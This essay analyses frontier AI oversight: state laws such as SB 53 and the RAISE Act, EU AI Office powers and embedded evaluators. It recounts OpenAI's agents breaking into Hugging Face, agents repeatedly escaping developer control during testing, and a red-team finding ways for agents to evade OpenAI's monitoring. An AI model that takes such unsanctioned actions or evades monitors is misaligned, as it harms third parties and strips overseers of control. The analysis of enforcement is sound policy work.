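Without a federal statute on frontier AI, several states have written their own. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

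New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Gujarat experiment suggests that these audits will be more useful if developers can't choose their auditors.

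The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in mid-2026. These laws therefore probably work mostly through publicity and the threat of further lawsuits, so it matters what companies have to disclose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

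Federal opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them since 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. An attempt to attach an override to the annual defense bill failed later in the year. The Federal Communications Commission considered using its own authority to override state laws, and 24 attorneys general opposed this in a letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

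An executive order can't repeal a state law. In November 2026, California's law was still in force and New York had begun to register developers. But a single act of Congress could override all three state laws. State attorneys general would probably keep some older powers, such as enforcing laws against fraud, unless Congress took those away too.

### Europe's two levels

The EU's AI Act makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National authorities supervise most systems that companies build for particular uses, such as sorting job applications. This lets national officials deal with local employers and hospitals while one office deals with the few companies that build frontier models.

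On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. No American body in the table can do all of this without going to court.

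Whether the AI Office will use these powers is less certain. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that the Act has faltered because the EU has repeatedly delayed it and because enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The American companies that would face enforcement also supply much of the AI Europe depends on.

It is also unclear how far the Act protects people outside the EU. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller safety documents only for its European customers. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that follow the code will find it cheaper to use one safe version worldwide.

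### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the private evaluator, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

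The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. A bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. A bank examiner also works for an agency that can penalize the bank. But an embedded evaluator can notice things that a company would never put in a report to a regulator, and because the evaluator has the right to publish, the company can't simply keep an unwelcome finding to itself.

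METR showed the value of this access in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Over three weeks, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety organization, found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring one important kind of training. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to cover that training. Because OpenAI was willing to act on the findings, the case doesn't show what an evaluator could do if a company refused.

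METR works inside both companies, so if it overlooked a danger or grew too close to them, both would lose part of their outside scrutiny.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The way institutions responded when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the whole arrangement.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, noticed it before OpenAI, the developer, did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the attack lasted about two and a half days. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. Like a farmer in Valencia whose water fails to arrive, Hugging Face had a loss to notice and a reason to complain.

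OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and published its own account. It also let three outside researchers investigate at its offices, within agreed limits, and METR published their findings in August. Other testers had run into similar trouble. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems three times, and Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten rounds of testing.

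California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Unlike METR, Bonta could issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered them mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but, according to the complaint, refused to give details of all the incidents.

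California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, almost four months after the company's announcement. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. The court has not yet ruled.

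The complaint's title page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. A break-in that injures nobody may therefore fall outside the reporting rule. The state was still able to sue under older, broader laws, but only after the harm had happened.

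Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have ordered the company to stop its tests. Several bodies had some power to do so, but each had a serious limitation.

| Who could have ordered a halt | Limitation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | By its own account, it didn't know that it had lost control |
| The Commerce Department | Export controls could keep foreigners away from the model, but American staff could have gone on testing it |
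| A California judge | Somebody first had to bring a case with enough evidence |
| The EU AI Office | Its powers began in August, and the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market |

Export controls had shut down Anthropic's models in an evening because those models had customers everywhere. The same power would have had much less effect on an experimental model, which has no customers. The law therefore protected the public most after a company released a model, but the danger at Hugging Face came from models still being tested.

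### Four conditions for an effective enforcer

The evidence on capture and competence suggests that an enforcer should be appointed by someone independent, should not be chosen by the company it regulates, should be able to act without another body's permission, and should have enough expertise.

| Body | Independent appointment | Not chosen by the company | Can act alone | Enough expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
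| Accord auditors | No | No | No | Depends on whom the company hires |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly | No | Only to publish | Probably, within their scope |
| Commerce Department | From the companies, but not from the president | Yes | Yes | Disputed by Anthropic in June |
| State attorneys general | Yes | Yes | Can investigate and sue, but a judge decides | Unproven |
| EU AI Office | From the companies and the US president | Yes | Yes | Too few specialists |

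The AI Office comes closest to meeting all four. Its main weakness is the staff shortage that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, which European governments could reduce fairly quickly by spending more. An auditor's dependence on the company that hires it is harder to fix, because companies would have to give up the right to choose their auditors.

Voters elect the state attorneys general in California, New York and Illinois, so a successful case against a famous company can help their careers. This gives them the kind of personal motive Madison relied on, and a reason to act even when the federal government chooses not to. It could also lead them to pick cases that are popular with voters, and an AI company can support their campaigns or those of their opponents.

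### Healthy redundancy, or many observers and few enforcers

One can see this patchwork as redundancy that works. Bonta sued without asking the federal government, which had just signed a friendly agreement with OpenAI. According to Boone, at least eight states were already suing the company over harms from its chatbot. Florida's case was the first of these, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Hugging Face, METR and California each added facts that the others lacked, so a company that wanted to hide the whole story would have had to silence all of them. A single American AI agency might have coordinated the response better, but the president could have ordered it not to act.

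The less favorable view is that most of these bodies can only monitor AI. Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had rules or guidance in at least three of the four areas studied, which ranged from risk assessment to incident reporting, but only 22% of the provisions were binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings, and outside the EU no jurisdiction required developers to have their models evaluated. The jurisdictions' prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone causes harm.

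More observers don't make up for a shortage of enforcers, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each observer independently has a 50% chance of finding and publishing a breach, and each enforcer independently has a 30% chance of acting on a published breach.

| Observers | Enforcers | Chance that a breach brings a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 1 | 29% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 2 | 49% |

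With five observers already in place, adding a sixth would have almost no effect on the chance of a penalty, while adding a second enforcer would raise it by about 20 percentage points. These figures are invented, but the Gujarat experiment suggests the same conclusion, since honest audits reduced pollution mostly where the Board was ready to punish it.

Publication may still do some good without a penalty, as OpenAI's response to METR shows, and the state lawsuits mean that the United States has more than one enforcer. The favorable view is therefore fairly convincing about discovering and punishing a breach, though much weaker about preventing one. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a project that could do great harm should require several approvals, but in July 2026 OpenAI needed no one else's consent to run the tests that led to the break-in.
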